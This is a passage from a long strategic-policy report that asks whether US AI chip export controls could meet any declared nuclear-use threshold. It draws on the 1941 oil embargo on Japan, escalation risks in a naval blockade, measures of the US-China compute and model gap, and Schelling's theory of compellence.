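That is the closest an economic measure comes to meeting any known Chinese condition for a nuclear threat, and it would take a long war to reach that point. Even then, negotiating would end the blockade, while a nuclear strike would not bring in oil for China, just as it would not for North Korea. Chinese leaders would probably see this, especially if they share their experts' doubts about controlling a nuclear war.

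### Talmadge's argument: a threat to the weapons themselves

A war could also lead to nuclear use without any economic harm. Talmadge (2017), in *Would China Go Nuclear?*, argues that American conventional operations might threaten China's ability to retaliate, whether or not Washington intended it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The United States would want to destroy the missiles, radars, command posts and submarines that endanger its own forces.
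2. Some of these support China's nuclear forces too, or are hard to distinguish from ones that do.
3. As the losses mounted, Chinese leaders would have to guess whether the United States was trying to disarm them. In wartime, with damaged communications, they might assume the worst.
4. They might then see limited nuclear use as the least bad choice, despite the pledge, because waiting could leave them with nothing to retaliate with.

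This fits the ambiguity that Cunningham and Fravel found in 2015, since both concern conventional attacks on nuclear forces. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, disagrees about the likelihood of a nuclear exchange, which he had put "somewhere between nil and zero". In Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), he objected that Talmadge assumes the United States would open with an all-out assault on Chinese military targets. The new silos also support his view, because a larger and more dispersed force is harder to destroy by accident.

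Blair's objection works well for a distant blockade, because warships at Malacca would be nowhere near China's missile bases and Talmadge's argument would apply only if the fighting spread. The objection is much weaker for Mirski's inner ring. Mirski counts 71 American and Japanese attack submarines and imagines a third of them on station, which would put about two dozen off China's coast, in the waters that China's missile submarines must cross when they leave port. An American captain hunting Chinese attack submarines might sink a missile submarine by mistake, and Beijing could not easily tell that it was a mistake. So the blockade might endanger China's nuclear forces within days, long before the country ran short of fuel.

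### Measures milder than a blockade

Sanctions and export controls lack the features that make a blockade of China dangerous. They don't put submarines near Chinese ports, destroy radars or force a Chinese captain to decide quickly whether to fire. None of the four situations in the 2004 manual covers them. Talmadge's argument doesn't apply either, because a company that refuses to sell a chip doesn't threaten China's missiles. If five months without seaborne oil would probably not lead China to use nuclear weapons unless a war went very badly, a slower loss of computing power is even less likely to.

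The comparison is imperfect, because leaders don't rank threats only by how quickly they do harm. Oil would flow again once a blockade ended, but Beijing might fear that it could never regain a lost technological lead. Talmadge (2021) also told a US congressional commission that a more competitive nuclear relationship would have important consequences even in peacetime. During a trade dispute, both sides can consider each other's arsenals without mentioning them.

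A mild measure could become much more dangerous if a navy enforced it. Suppose the United States began boarding freighters in the South China Sea to look for smuggled AI chips, and China sent a destroyer to escort the next one. Even if the cargo were worth less than either warship, the two captains would face the same choices as in a blockade, and Zhu's old argument that a Chinese warship counts as Chinese territory would become relevant.

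## The 1941 oil embargo on Japan as a comparison for chip controls

Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, about four months after losing American oil and before any country had nuclear weapons. Writers who warn that severe economic pressure leads to war often cite the case. North Korea, Russia and China have also lived under economic pressure, but they have not attacked the countries that imposed it. American warships did not stop tankers in 1941, so the embargo was closer to sanctions and export controls than to a blockade.

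### From the asset freeze to the oil cutoff

Japan had been at war in China since 1937 and bought about 80 percent of its oil from the United States, according to Financial History (2020). In a telegram that American codebreakers intercepted, the Japanese Government (1941) put its imports of American oil from 1938 to 1940 at an average of 4 million tons a year.

Japan's talks on buying oil from the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, collapsed in June 1941. In July Japan got Vichy France to let Japanese troops into southern Indochina, within reach of the Dutch oil fields. On July 25 President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, and on August 1 he announced a ban on oil exports to "aggressor countries", according to JACAR, a Japanese historical archive.

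The United Press Association's *Embargo on Oil* reported that the order stopped motor and aviation fuel but allowed other petroleum products up to the usual pre-war quantities. But under the freeze, Japan also needed a license to pay for each shipment. Friar Musings' *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes how Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, interpreted the freeze so strictly that nearly all American oil shipments stopped. Britain and the Dutch East Indies cut Japan off too.

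### Why waiting looked worse than fighting

Foreign estimates of Japan's oil stocks varied widely. According to Warships Research's *Japanese naval oil storage on 27 June 1941* (2024), the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported figures from 6 million to 10.8 million tons, along with a Dutch estimate that Japan used about 5 million tons of crude a year. Japan's own Planning Board counted 8.4 million tons in the home islands. At 5 million tons a year, that stock would have lasted 20 months without imports.

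The board's president, Teiichi Suzuki, gave a gloomier forecast in early September. In *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* (1941), he warned that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even under the strictest civilian rationing. He may have left out oil that the armed forces already held, as the Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) had done in July.

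On October 30 Suzuki presented forecasts that assumed war would begin in December and Japan would capture the southern oil fields within four or five months. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a postwar history by former Japanese officers, gives the forecast oil stocks and the expected output of the captured fields. These figures can be used to calculate how much oil the planners expected to use.

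| Year of war | Stock at start (million tons) | Oil from captured fields | Implied use | Stock at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.40 | 0.85 | 6.70 | 2.55 |
| Second | 2.55 | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| Third | 0.15 | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

At the end of the second year, Japan would have had enough oil in the home islands for about 11 days of war. Any delay would have used up that margin:

1. Four more months of peace, at 5 million tons a year, would have cost about 1.7 million tons and left 6.7 million in March 1942.
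2. After a year of war, Japan would have had roughly 0.9 million tons left.
3. In the second year it would have used 200,000 tons a month more than the captured fields supplied, so it would have run out in the fifth month.

Suzuki reached much the same answer. If war began in March, he said, demand would exceed supply by the middle of the second year.

Delay also hurt Japan because the United States was rearming. In *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, Nagano (1941) predicted that American forces would be difficult for Japan to oppose by the second half of 1942. According to *Conclusions Reached After Study* (1941), the armies in the Philippines and Malaya were growing by about 4,000 men a month. The study's foreign policy section favored waiting until March, but its military section called such a delay ruinous, and Japan's leaders settled on early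 December at the latest.

These calculations compared fighting now with fighting later and left out a settlement on American terms. According to JACAR, on October 12 Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe and his foreign minister raised the possibility of withdrawing troops from China, and the army minister, Hideki Tojo, strongly opposed it. Tojo replaced Konoe within a week.

The forecasts were also too optimistic about shipping. Japan captured the oil fields, and in August 1943 its tankers were bringing home about 1.75 million barrels a month, an annual rate of around 2.9 million tons and slightly more than planned. Then American submarines began targeting the tankers. By October 1944 shipments had fallen to 300,000 barrels a month, according to Financial History, and by the following April they had practically stopped.

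In the *Imperial Rescript, December 8, 1941* (Japan Times & Advertiser, 1941), the emperor declared war and accused America and Britain of "a direct severance of economic relations, menacing gravely the existence of Our Empire". A threat to the state's existence is the strongest label a government can give economic pressure, and here it accompanied a war. But the rescript appeared after the attack on Pearl Harbor, when Japan needed a justification. The emperor also complained about Western support for China and military preparations around Japan, so the rescript doesn't show that the loss of trade alone would have been enough for war.

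### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Political scientist Dale Copeland's trade expectations theory is a general explanation for such decisions. According to *When Trade Leads to War* (Copeland 2022), trade makes a country richer and eventually stronger, but also leaves it vulnerable to being cut off. Leaders accept this vulnerability as long as they expect trade to continue. If they come to expect lasting restrictions, they foresee economic and then military decline, and may decide to fight while they are still strong.

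Suppose two countries each lose most of their oil imports today and each have a year's supply in storage. The first expects its suppliers to resume exports within six months, so it can wait. The second expects no more oil. Their present losses are the same, but only the second has a reason to attack before its stored oil runs out.

The theory fits the autumn of 1941 quite well. Japan was losing about as much oil in August as in November, but its hope of getting the oil back shrank as talks with Washington failed. On November 5 its leaders decided to go to war in early December unless negotiations succeeded by December 1. In the telegram that American codebreakers intercepted on November 26, Japan sought 4 million tons of oil a year from the United States and another million from the Dutch, together roughly enough for a year's use. The same day, Secretary of State Cordell Hull demanded that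 Japan withdraw from China. Japanese leaders concluded the next day that war was inevitable.

But the military timetable can also explain the date, since the chiefs of staff wanted most of the southern campaign finished by mid-March in case the Soviet Union attacked. Expectations are also hard to measure separately from a government's aims. Japan's outlook for trade was bleak partly because it refused to leave China. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Copeland's book, a reviewer who shared his intuition about economics had doubts about both his theory and his research design.

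### Expansion as the cause

The rival explanation is that Japan's expansion caused both the embargo and the war. On July 2, more than three weeks before the freeze, an imperial conference approved an advance to the south and preparations for war with Britain and the United States. Under the policy, Japan would "not hesitate" to fight them. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, another history by former Japanese officers, says the policy was not yet a decision for war, but acknowledges that occupying southern Indochina prompted the embargo.

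The officers' other history calls the embargo a "complete surprise" to the government and the high command. That is hard to believe because, according to Defense Media Network, the army's chief of staff, Hajime Sugiyama, had said that occupying Indochina would "certainly provoke" Britain and the United States. Former officers also had an interest in presenting the war as forced on them.

*Memorandum by Miss Ruth Bacon of the Division of Far Eastern Affairs* explained that the State Department had held back from a full oil embargo because it might drive Japan to use force against British or Dutch possessions. By 1941 Bacon thought the German invasion of the Soviet Union had made a prompt Japanese move less likely, but Japan attacked within months.

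In *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988), the political scientist Scott Sagan treats the war as a mutual failure of deterrence. Japan and the United States each tried and failed to frighten the other out of its next move. He thinks Japan's leaders debated at length whether to give up their ambitions in Asia or fight a much stronger country, both of which they found repugnant. He rejects the idea that they rushed irrationally into national suicide.

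The embargo shows how a threat can stop deterring once a government carries it out. While the United States still sold Japan oil, Japan risked losing that supply by seizing the Dutch fields. After August it had already lost the supply and could regain it only by undoing years of conquest, which made the embargo an attempt at compellence. Jeffrey Record, whose study the Star-Advertiser summarized, calls Japan a "serial aggressor state" but also accuses Washington of "grievous miscalculation".

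Japan's expansion probably explains why it was in conflict with the United States and why it found the terms for peace unacceptable. The embargo better explains why Japan attacked in 1941 instead of waiting to see whether Germany won in Europe. So the case supports the claim that an embargo can hasten a war with a country already conquering its neighbors, which is narrower than the claim people usually draw from it.

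### Who compares chips with oil

The hedge fund founder Ray Dalio said of American chip restrictions on China, "Chips is like oil back then," according to Fortune (2023). The Washington Examiner's *Biden’s justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* supports the restrictions but compares them with the American export controls that pushed Japan to lash out. ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, an interview about Nicholas Mulder's history of sanctions, compares the chip controls with the "ABCD circle" of America, Britain, China and the Dutch. It also uses the phrase "temporal claustrophobia" for the feeling that time is running out.

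Copeland draws the most specific comparison. He wrote in August 2022 that China's chances of catching up with the United States depended on Taiwanese chips, just as Japan's position had depended on foreign oil. He argued that Beijing might decide to take Taiwan if it suspected that Washington would cut off its supply. He urged the Biden administration to reassure China about access to chips, though not to the machines that make them. Less than two months later, Washington imposed its first countrywide chip controls on China.

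China has not invaded Taiwan in the four years since. That counts somewhat against the comparison, but it is a weak test of Copeland's theory because the controls covered only the more advanced chips and Beijing still had reason to expect to regain access to some of those chips.

### Stocks, substitutes and time

Oil is used up when a ship burns it, but a chip can be used for years before it fails or becomes too expensive to run. According to *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026), the United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 15 percent, a ratio of roughly five to one. If the American total doubled and China's stayed the same, the ratio would rise to roughly ten to one without China losing any computing power.

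China therefore has no equivalent of Suzuki's date in June or July when the fuel would run out. Nagano's warning about American rearmament is a much closer parallel. He feared that Japan would fall too far behind to fight, and a Chinese leader could fear the same about AI even if every Chinese chip kept working.

China also has better substitutes than Japan had, because it can use homemade, smuggled and rented chips. Japan tried to make liquid fuel from coal, with little success, and its other main suppliers joined the embargo. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares today's controls with CoCom, the Western system that restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. It finds that CoCom failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union and that the current controls are similarly porous.

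Pham and Scholten complain that Washington's repeated reversals on chips waste the time the controls are supposed to gain. By Copeland's logic, the same reversals make war less likely, because Chinese leaders can hope the next negotiation will bring more chips. The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad gives them less reason for hope, but it is still far milder than what Japan faced in 1941.

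### Oil fields and chip plants

Japan's planners thought they could solve their oil problem by conquest. They expected to take the Philippines within 53 days, Malaya within 100 and the Dutch East Indies within 150. The Otago Daily Times' *Pacific Crisis* (1941) reported that the Dutch had plans to destroy the oil installations before Japan could capture them. But this would leave the oil underground, and Japan could drill new wells.

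Taiwan's chip plants look like a similar prize. Copeland notes that in June 2022 a prominent Chinese economist urged China to seize them if Washington imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Collins and Erickson (*Annexation of Taiwan*, 2024) think Beijing would want to capture much of the island's industry intact.

Pham and Scholten reject the parallel with the oil fields. The plants of TSMC, Taiwan's leading chipmaker, need lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, German optics, American design software and Japanese chemicals. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely. An invader could capture factories that produce nothing, and even Copeland warns that a war might destroy them by accident. This is a strong objection to the idea that China would invade to obtain chips.

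But China might gain from depriving the United States of Taiwanese chips even if it couldn't make any itself. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, note that the leading American AI chips come mostly from Taiwan. If Chinese leaders feared that the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI, they might attack Taiwan to slow American progress. Japan had no such option, since destroying the oil fields in the Dutch East Indies would not have given it the oil it needed.

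In this respect, chips could be more dangerous than oil. China could also be tempted to attack Taiwan sooner, because the plants TSMC is building in Arizona would reduce American dependence on the island. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States could do without Taiwan's chip industry before 2030, so an attack would do the most damage before then. They still expect politics to matter most in any Chinese decision about Taiwan. An attack would also hurt China, which buys many ordinary chips from the island.

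### Fighting a nuclear-armed opponent

Nagano admitted in September 1941 that Japan could not invade the United States or break its will to fight. He hoped Japan could seize a defensible position early and outlast its enemy. A country that attacked American forces today would risk nuclear retaliation, so seizing territory quickly would offer much less protection. That makes a deliberate gamble like Japan's less attractive, though Japan's leaders also knew they were risking ruin.

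China's own nuclear weapons could make it more willing to attack Taiwan if Beijing thought they would keep the United States out of the war. Collins and Erickson quote a Pentagon assessment that Beijing sees its strategic deterrent, which includes its nuclear forces, as a "trump card" for unification. China could use its nuclear weapons to deter US intervention while it attacked with conventional forces, without claiming that chip controls threatened its existence.

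## Could an AI gap caused by chip controls meet a declared nuclear threshold?

A government could directly link chip controls to nuclear weapons by announcing that falling behind in AI meets one of its conditions for nuclear use. None of the four governments is known to have done this. For the claim to be credible, the controls would have to have caused the gap, and the wording of the government's nuclear doctrine would have to cover it.

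### The size of the gap in late 2026

China is very far behind the United States in compute but only a few months behind in published AI models.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the AI research group Epoch AI, estimates the computing power of one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the chips could draw, and Huawei's estimated sales to infer which chips they were. They concluded that the site, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, had as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much. The Horinger estimate is rough, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top figure is only about an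 eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

The gap in chip production is wider still. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. The two countries' total stocks are closer, at roughly one to five by Pham and Scholten's figures, probably because China also holds many American chips that it bought or smuggled in. An official could therefore reasonably say that China is behind by a factor of five, 14 or 25.

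The gap in model performance is much smaller. For models whose parameters anyone can download, which include the leading Chinese ones, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was at a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the proprietary models. These figures leave out private models, so the gap between the best American and Chinese systems could be larger. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China's AI models level with those of the G7 countries and their partners, but describes the G7 side as dominant in semiconductors.

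Armed forces don't publish how well they use AI. AI models' hacking ability is the closest public measure, because an attacker could use it against a military command network. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored where the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

That makes China's lag in cyber look about twice as long as its general lag, but CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found a shorter lag in cyber than overall. In its tests, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched a December 2025 American model in overall ability and a February 2026 one in cyber. The extra lag in cyber may therefore come from the choice of tests.

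### How much of the gap the controls explain

We can't observe what Chinese AI would look like without the controls, but Huawei's history offers a rough before-and-after comparison. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former US official Chris McGuire says that in 2019 Huawei designed the most powerful AI chip in the world, on paper, and TSMC made it. Washington then cut Huawei off from TSMC. By McGuire's account, Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, and its chip that year was much further behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 flagship chip delivers about half the performance of an H100.

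McGuire worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, so he has some motive to credit the controls, but the engineering evidence supports him. Because the controls keep the best lithography machines out of China, Huawei's supplier SMIC fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used in Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign-made units before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year.

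The gap also has causes that have little to do with the controls. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei chips, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. Beijing also turned down some of the American chips available to it. The controls probably explain most of the gap in chip quality and a good part of the gap in quantity. Their effect on Chinese models is much harder to judge, because the gap between models is only a few months.

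### Is the gap widening?

The gap between China's largest data centers and the world's largest is probably widening. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that Huawei's Horinger data center will grow from 81,000 H100-equivalents to 141,000 in the 15 months to early 2028. If the record keeps doubling at the same rate, it will more than quadruple in that time, and Horinger will fall from 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest site to about 3 percent. Another Chinese site could grow faster.

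The trend in chip production is more complicated. Nvidia's best chip is already about seven times as powerful on paper as Huawei's, and Epoch AI expects this to reach roughly 17.5 times next year. Meanwhile, Chinese factories are learning to make more memory. Epoch AI's model of what Huawei could produce with Chinese-made memory alone multiplies two ratios:

- In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a gap of nearly 200 times.
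- In 2028 it has 11 times as much memory and gets 9 times as much from each gigabyte, for a gap of about 100 times.

By this measure the gap halves. But Huawei's actual output in 2026 is only about 25 times smaller than Nvidia's, because Huawei is still using up foreign memory and putting a cheaper, slower type in some of its chips. If it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could fall from nearly 4 percent of Nvidia's to about 1 percent by 2028, even as its suppliers improved.

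The gap between models shows no clear trend. Of the major Chinese releases that Raschka lists, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. In cyber, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the lag had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months for more recent models.

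Rented chips help explain how Chinese companies keep up with so little hardware of their own. In October 2026 the Russian trade site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that foreign cloud services would give China the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds Huawei's entire annual output. The forecast came out three weeks before the US rule on remote access, which could cut off much of this supply. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, that rule will be one of the first explanations to check.

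### An argument for meeting the threshold

A complaint that chip controls slow economic growth would be a long way from any nuclear threshold. An official would do better to argue that the controls endanger the nuclear weapons themselves. The argument would need five premises:

1. A rival is denying the state advanced chips deliberately and with hostile intent.
2. The denial produces a lasting gap in AI.
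3. The gap will let the rival defeat the state's second-strike force, or coerce the state at will.
4. This threatens the state's sovereignty or existence.
5. The state's nuclear doctrine covers such a threat even without an armed attack.

If all five were true, the threshold would be met. The official's argument fails if any one of them is false, because only these steps connect the controls to the doctrine.

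### Is the denial deliberate and hostile?

The denial is certainly deliberate, since Washington publishes the rules, and many American sources discuss the intent behind it. In September 2022 President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* more bluntly describes the controls as a way to "strangle China's compute pipeline" and says that they and American industrial policy together aim to push China back as far as possible. A think tank doesn't speak for the US government, but a Chinese official could quote that phrase as an equivalent of Kidwai's "economic strangling".

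Washington's actions provide more mixed evidence. It has approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. A government bent on disarming China would be unlikely to offer it chips that good for 25 percent of the revenue. The official could still call the controls hostile, since their purpose is to hold China back, but would have to explain why Washington keeps trying to sell China the chips.

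### Will the gap last?

The official has a good case on compute. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei's long-term plan is to stack layers of circuits, but it plans its first AI chip of this kind for 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to ship one. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

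China has an advantage in electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that its huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the AI gap. Cheap power makes it easier to run large numbers of inefficient chips, but China would have to make the chips first.

A lasting gap in compute is much less certain to become a lasting gap in what AI can do. CSIS argues that China can do without parity in chips if it has enough in one place for a single Chinese lab to match the leading American labs. It thinks China can manage that for now, but expects the approach to fail once training one model takes millions of chips, perhaps by 2030. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) attributes the long-term trajectory of open models more to economics than to ability. On that view, Chinese labs could fall behind because they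 earn too little to pay for the next model, regardless of US chip controls.

The official's best reply is that today's models are the wrong thing to measure. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the country with more chips could run more of them, and a three-month lead might grow quickly until nobody could catch up. This is a serious possibility, and China is weakest in compute. But it is a forecast, and the official would be asking other governments to treat it as a present danger.

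### Could an AI lead defeat a second-strike force?

To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker has to destroy or disable nearly all of its weapons at about the same time. Suppose the state has 300 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one. On average, three launchers would survive, and the chance that none would is about 5 percent (0.99^300). To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate above 99.98 percent per launcher, and it would have to achieve this on the first attempt because it cannot rehearse the attack against the real target.

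AI could improve the attacker's odds by sifting satellite images for mobile launchers, helping track submarines and guiding missile defenses against whatever survived the first strike. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. But Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) that physical limits and countermeasures would make it very hard for even advanced AI to give an attacker enough confidence to strike.

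Timing also weakens the official's case. The lead in published models is a matter of months, but interceptors, satellites and undersea sensors take years to build. In that time the other side can dig silos, build decoys and put more missiles on trucks, as China has been doing. Very little of this requires advanced AI chips such as the H100, which did not exist when China built its nuclear deterrent.

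Cyberattack is the hardest case to dismiss, because it breaks the assumption that each launcher survives or fails independently. One flaw in a command network could disable all 300. An attacker with a lead of six or seven months might find that flaw first, and since one is enough, the defender has to fix them all. But the defender would have strong tools too. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, a model from the lagging side, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Chinese engineers can use such models to search their own networks for weaknesses. An attacker would also have to be almost certain that the hack had worked before risking a nuclear war on it.

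North Korea's case weakens the claim that a rival with better AI could coerce a nuclear-armed state at will. North Korea is presumably further behind in AI than any other nuclear-armed country, and the United States still hasn't been able to make it give up its weapons. A country that can destroy a few of its opponent's cities remains hard to coerce even if the opponent has much better AI.

Much more capable AI could change this. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state with sole control of AI far beyond human ability might find a way around nuclear deterrence, though they expect rivals to sabotage the project first. If they are right, the official's fear is reasonable. But that fear is about a future system, and the gap measured in late 2026 is far too small to support the claim that China's deterrent is about to fail.

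### From a weaker deterrent to a threat to existence

An AI gap that made a country's nuclear forces vulnerable would be dangerous, but it would not by itself end the state or its independence, because a rival would still have to decide to disarm it. For decades after its first nuclear test in 1964, China had a small arsenal that a superpower might have been able to destroy in a first strike. The country survived and kept its no-first-use pledge throughout.

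"Sovereignty" would be more useful to the official than "existence" because it can be interpreted more broadly. Grajewski writes that Russian leaders include economic autonomy in their idea of sovereignty, so Moscow could call almost any denial of technology a threat to it.

The argument would also be embarrassing to make. If a leader said that a chip shortage might soon let an enemy disarm the country, they would be telling that enemy, and their own citizens, that the country's nuclear deterrent might stop working. North Korea's officials describe their deterrent as "absolute and irresistible", so it would be awkward for them to say that it depended on access to Nvidia's chips.

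### Applying the doctrines

**Russia.** An AI gap meets none of the conditions for nuclear use in Russia's 2024 doctrine, which all involve something an adversary does to Russia, its allies or its forces. Paragraph 15 lists military risks that Russia seeks to deter, including missile defenses and high-precision weapons but not AI or computing. An official could argue that AI makes both more dangerous, but that would only make American AI a risk to deter, not a condition for nuclear use.

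AI could matter most under the clause on critical infrastructure. The clause would probably apply if an adversary used AI to hack early-warning radars, but not if the adversary merely owned a better hacking model or refused to sell Russia the chips to build one.

President Putin could still call chip controls a form of aggression, but the sovereignty clause specifies conventional weapons, so his claim would not fit its wording.

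China's no-first-use pledge has no exceptions, so it rules out nuclear use over an AI gap. Even the country's 2004 missile manual describes nuclear threats only in a conventional war.

A Chinese leader could say that American AI endangers the country's deterrent without breaking its no-first-use pledge. Countries with vulnerable nuclear forces usually build more missiles, hide them better or prepare to launch them on warning of an attack. The first two are consistent with no first use, and so is the third if the warning is of a nuclear attack. The ambiguity that Cunningham and Fravel describe concerns non-nuclear attacks on nuclear forces. It could become important if AI-assisted hackers got into China's nuclear command system, but chip controls involve no such attack.

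The last condition for nuclear use in North Korea's 2022 law is a catastrophic crisis for the state and its people. This is the loosest condition in any of these texts because it requires no attack. If an AI gap somehow caused such a crisis, the wording could cover it.

It is hard to see how an AI gap would meet a declared threshold. UN sanctions have barred North Korea from importing electronics and industrial machinery since 2017, and its officials have never claimed that the lack of chips was creating a crisis of this kind. Kim Jong Un could more easily cite the condition that allows nuclear use if an attack on the leadership is imminent. He could say that American AI had located him and was planning a strike. His claim would then rest on the alleged strike, and the AI would only be part of the evidence for it.

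**Pakistan.** Kidwai's conditions apply only to India, which doesn't control the supply of advanced AI chips. A broad reading of one condition, "economic strangling", could include denying Pakistan essential technology.

### What would change the answer

No declared nuclear threshold currently lists an AI gap as a condition for nuclear use, and only North Korea's could cover one as written. Amendments or official statements could change this.

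| State | Amendment that would matter | Statement that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | A new condition in paragraph 19 for losing the ability to retaliate, with no attack required | A formal note to Washington or NATO that treats denial of technology as aggression and mentions nuclear weapons |
| China | An exception to no first use for non-nuclear threats to its deterrent | Xi or a defense white paper saying that the pledge does not apply to a rival seeking a decisive lead in AI |
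| North Korea | None strictly needed | Kim saying that denial of technology has caused a catastrophic crisis for the state |
| Pakistan | A published doctrine that includes economic strangling by any country | The National Command Authority extending Kidwai's condition to technology |

Some smaller changes would be easy to misread. If China called advanced chips a core interest, that would raise the political stakes but would not change the pledge. A retired general's article proposing a nuclear response to chip controls would show that the idea was circulating, but it would not show that the government had adopted it.

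Russia might add AI or computing to the risks in paragraph 15 as an intermediate step. This would not create a nuclear threshold, but officials could copy the wording into a threat, as they did with the isolation clause in the 2026 note about Kaliningrad.

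## Would a nuclear threat over chip controls be believed?

Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin could tell Washington to lift its chip controls or risk nuclear war, regardless of China's no-first-use pledge or paragraph 19 of Russia's nuclear doctrine. The threat would work only if American officials believed it, and they would have good reasons to doubt it.

### Demanding that a rival undo something

The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, and used two cars to contrast it with deterrence. A driver who parks across a road deters others from using it, because anyone who wants to get through has to choose to crash. Compelling the parked driver to move is harder, because an approaching driver has to go so fast that only the parked driver can prevent a collision.

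Washington can leave the existing chip controls in place and do nothing. To force their removal, Beijing would have to start something dangerous and set a deadline, since a compellent threat without one can be ignored indefinitely. Schelling thinks the usual way to make such a threat believable is to begin hurting the other side and stop when it complies. That works with a trade ban, which a government can keep up for months, but it works badly with nuclear weapons because the first one used might start a war that neither side could stop.

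Lifting the controls under a nuclear threat would also look like surrender. If a threat deterred a new rule, officials could drop the draft and nobody outside would know why, but lifting a rule already in force is public. Washington has loosened its controls several times and could present each step as a trade deal, but that explanation would not work under a nuclear threat.

American officials would also wonder whether one concession would lead to more demands. Schelling points out that a demand to move back a mile is worth obeying only if the other side won't then demand a second mile. China objects to limits on chips, memory, chipmaking machines and rented computing power. If the United States lifted one of these limits under nuclear threat, it would expect demands to lift the others.

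Threatening nuclear war to prevent new controls would avoid some of these problems, but the threat would be vulnerable to what Schelling calls "salami tactics". In his example, a child told not to go in the water puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades, and no single step seems worth a fight. The United States has tightened its controls in much the same way since 2022. Each rule is small compared with a nuclear war, so Beijing would struggle to persuade anyone that the next rule would start one.

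### No obvious day to act

Schelling's closest parallel to an export control dates from June 1945. French troops had occupied part of northern Italy, and France announced that it would treat any effort by its allies to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Harry Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley. The pressure worked. It got around the French threat because withholding supplies did not require an attack and was not quite the sort of pressure that provokes a military response.

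Chip controls have the same advantage for Washington. If the world's largest data centers keep doubling their computing power every seven months, a country whose computing power stayed the same would fall behind them by about a third of a percent a day. The gap would become ruinous over several years, but a leader would lose very little by waiting one more day.

Waiting also leaves China with better options than a nuclear strike. Washington might relax the controls in the next negotiation, and Chinese companies can get chips in other ways in the meantime. A strike would end the negotiations and probably most of the trade.

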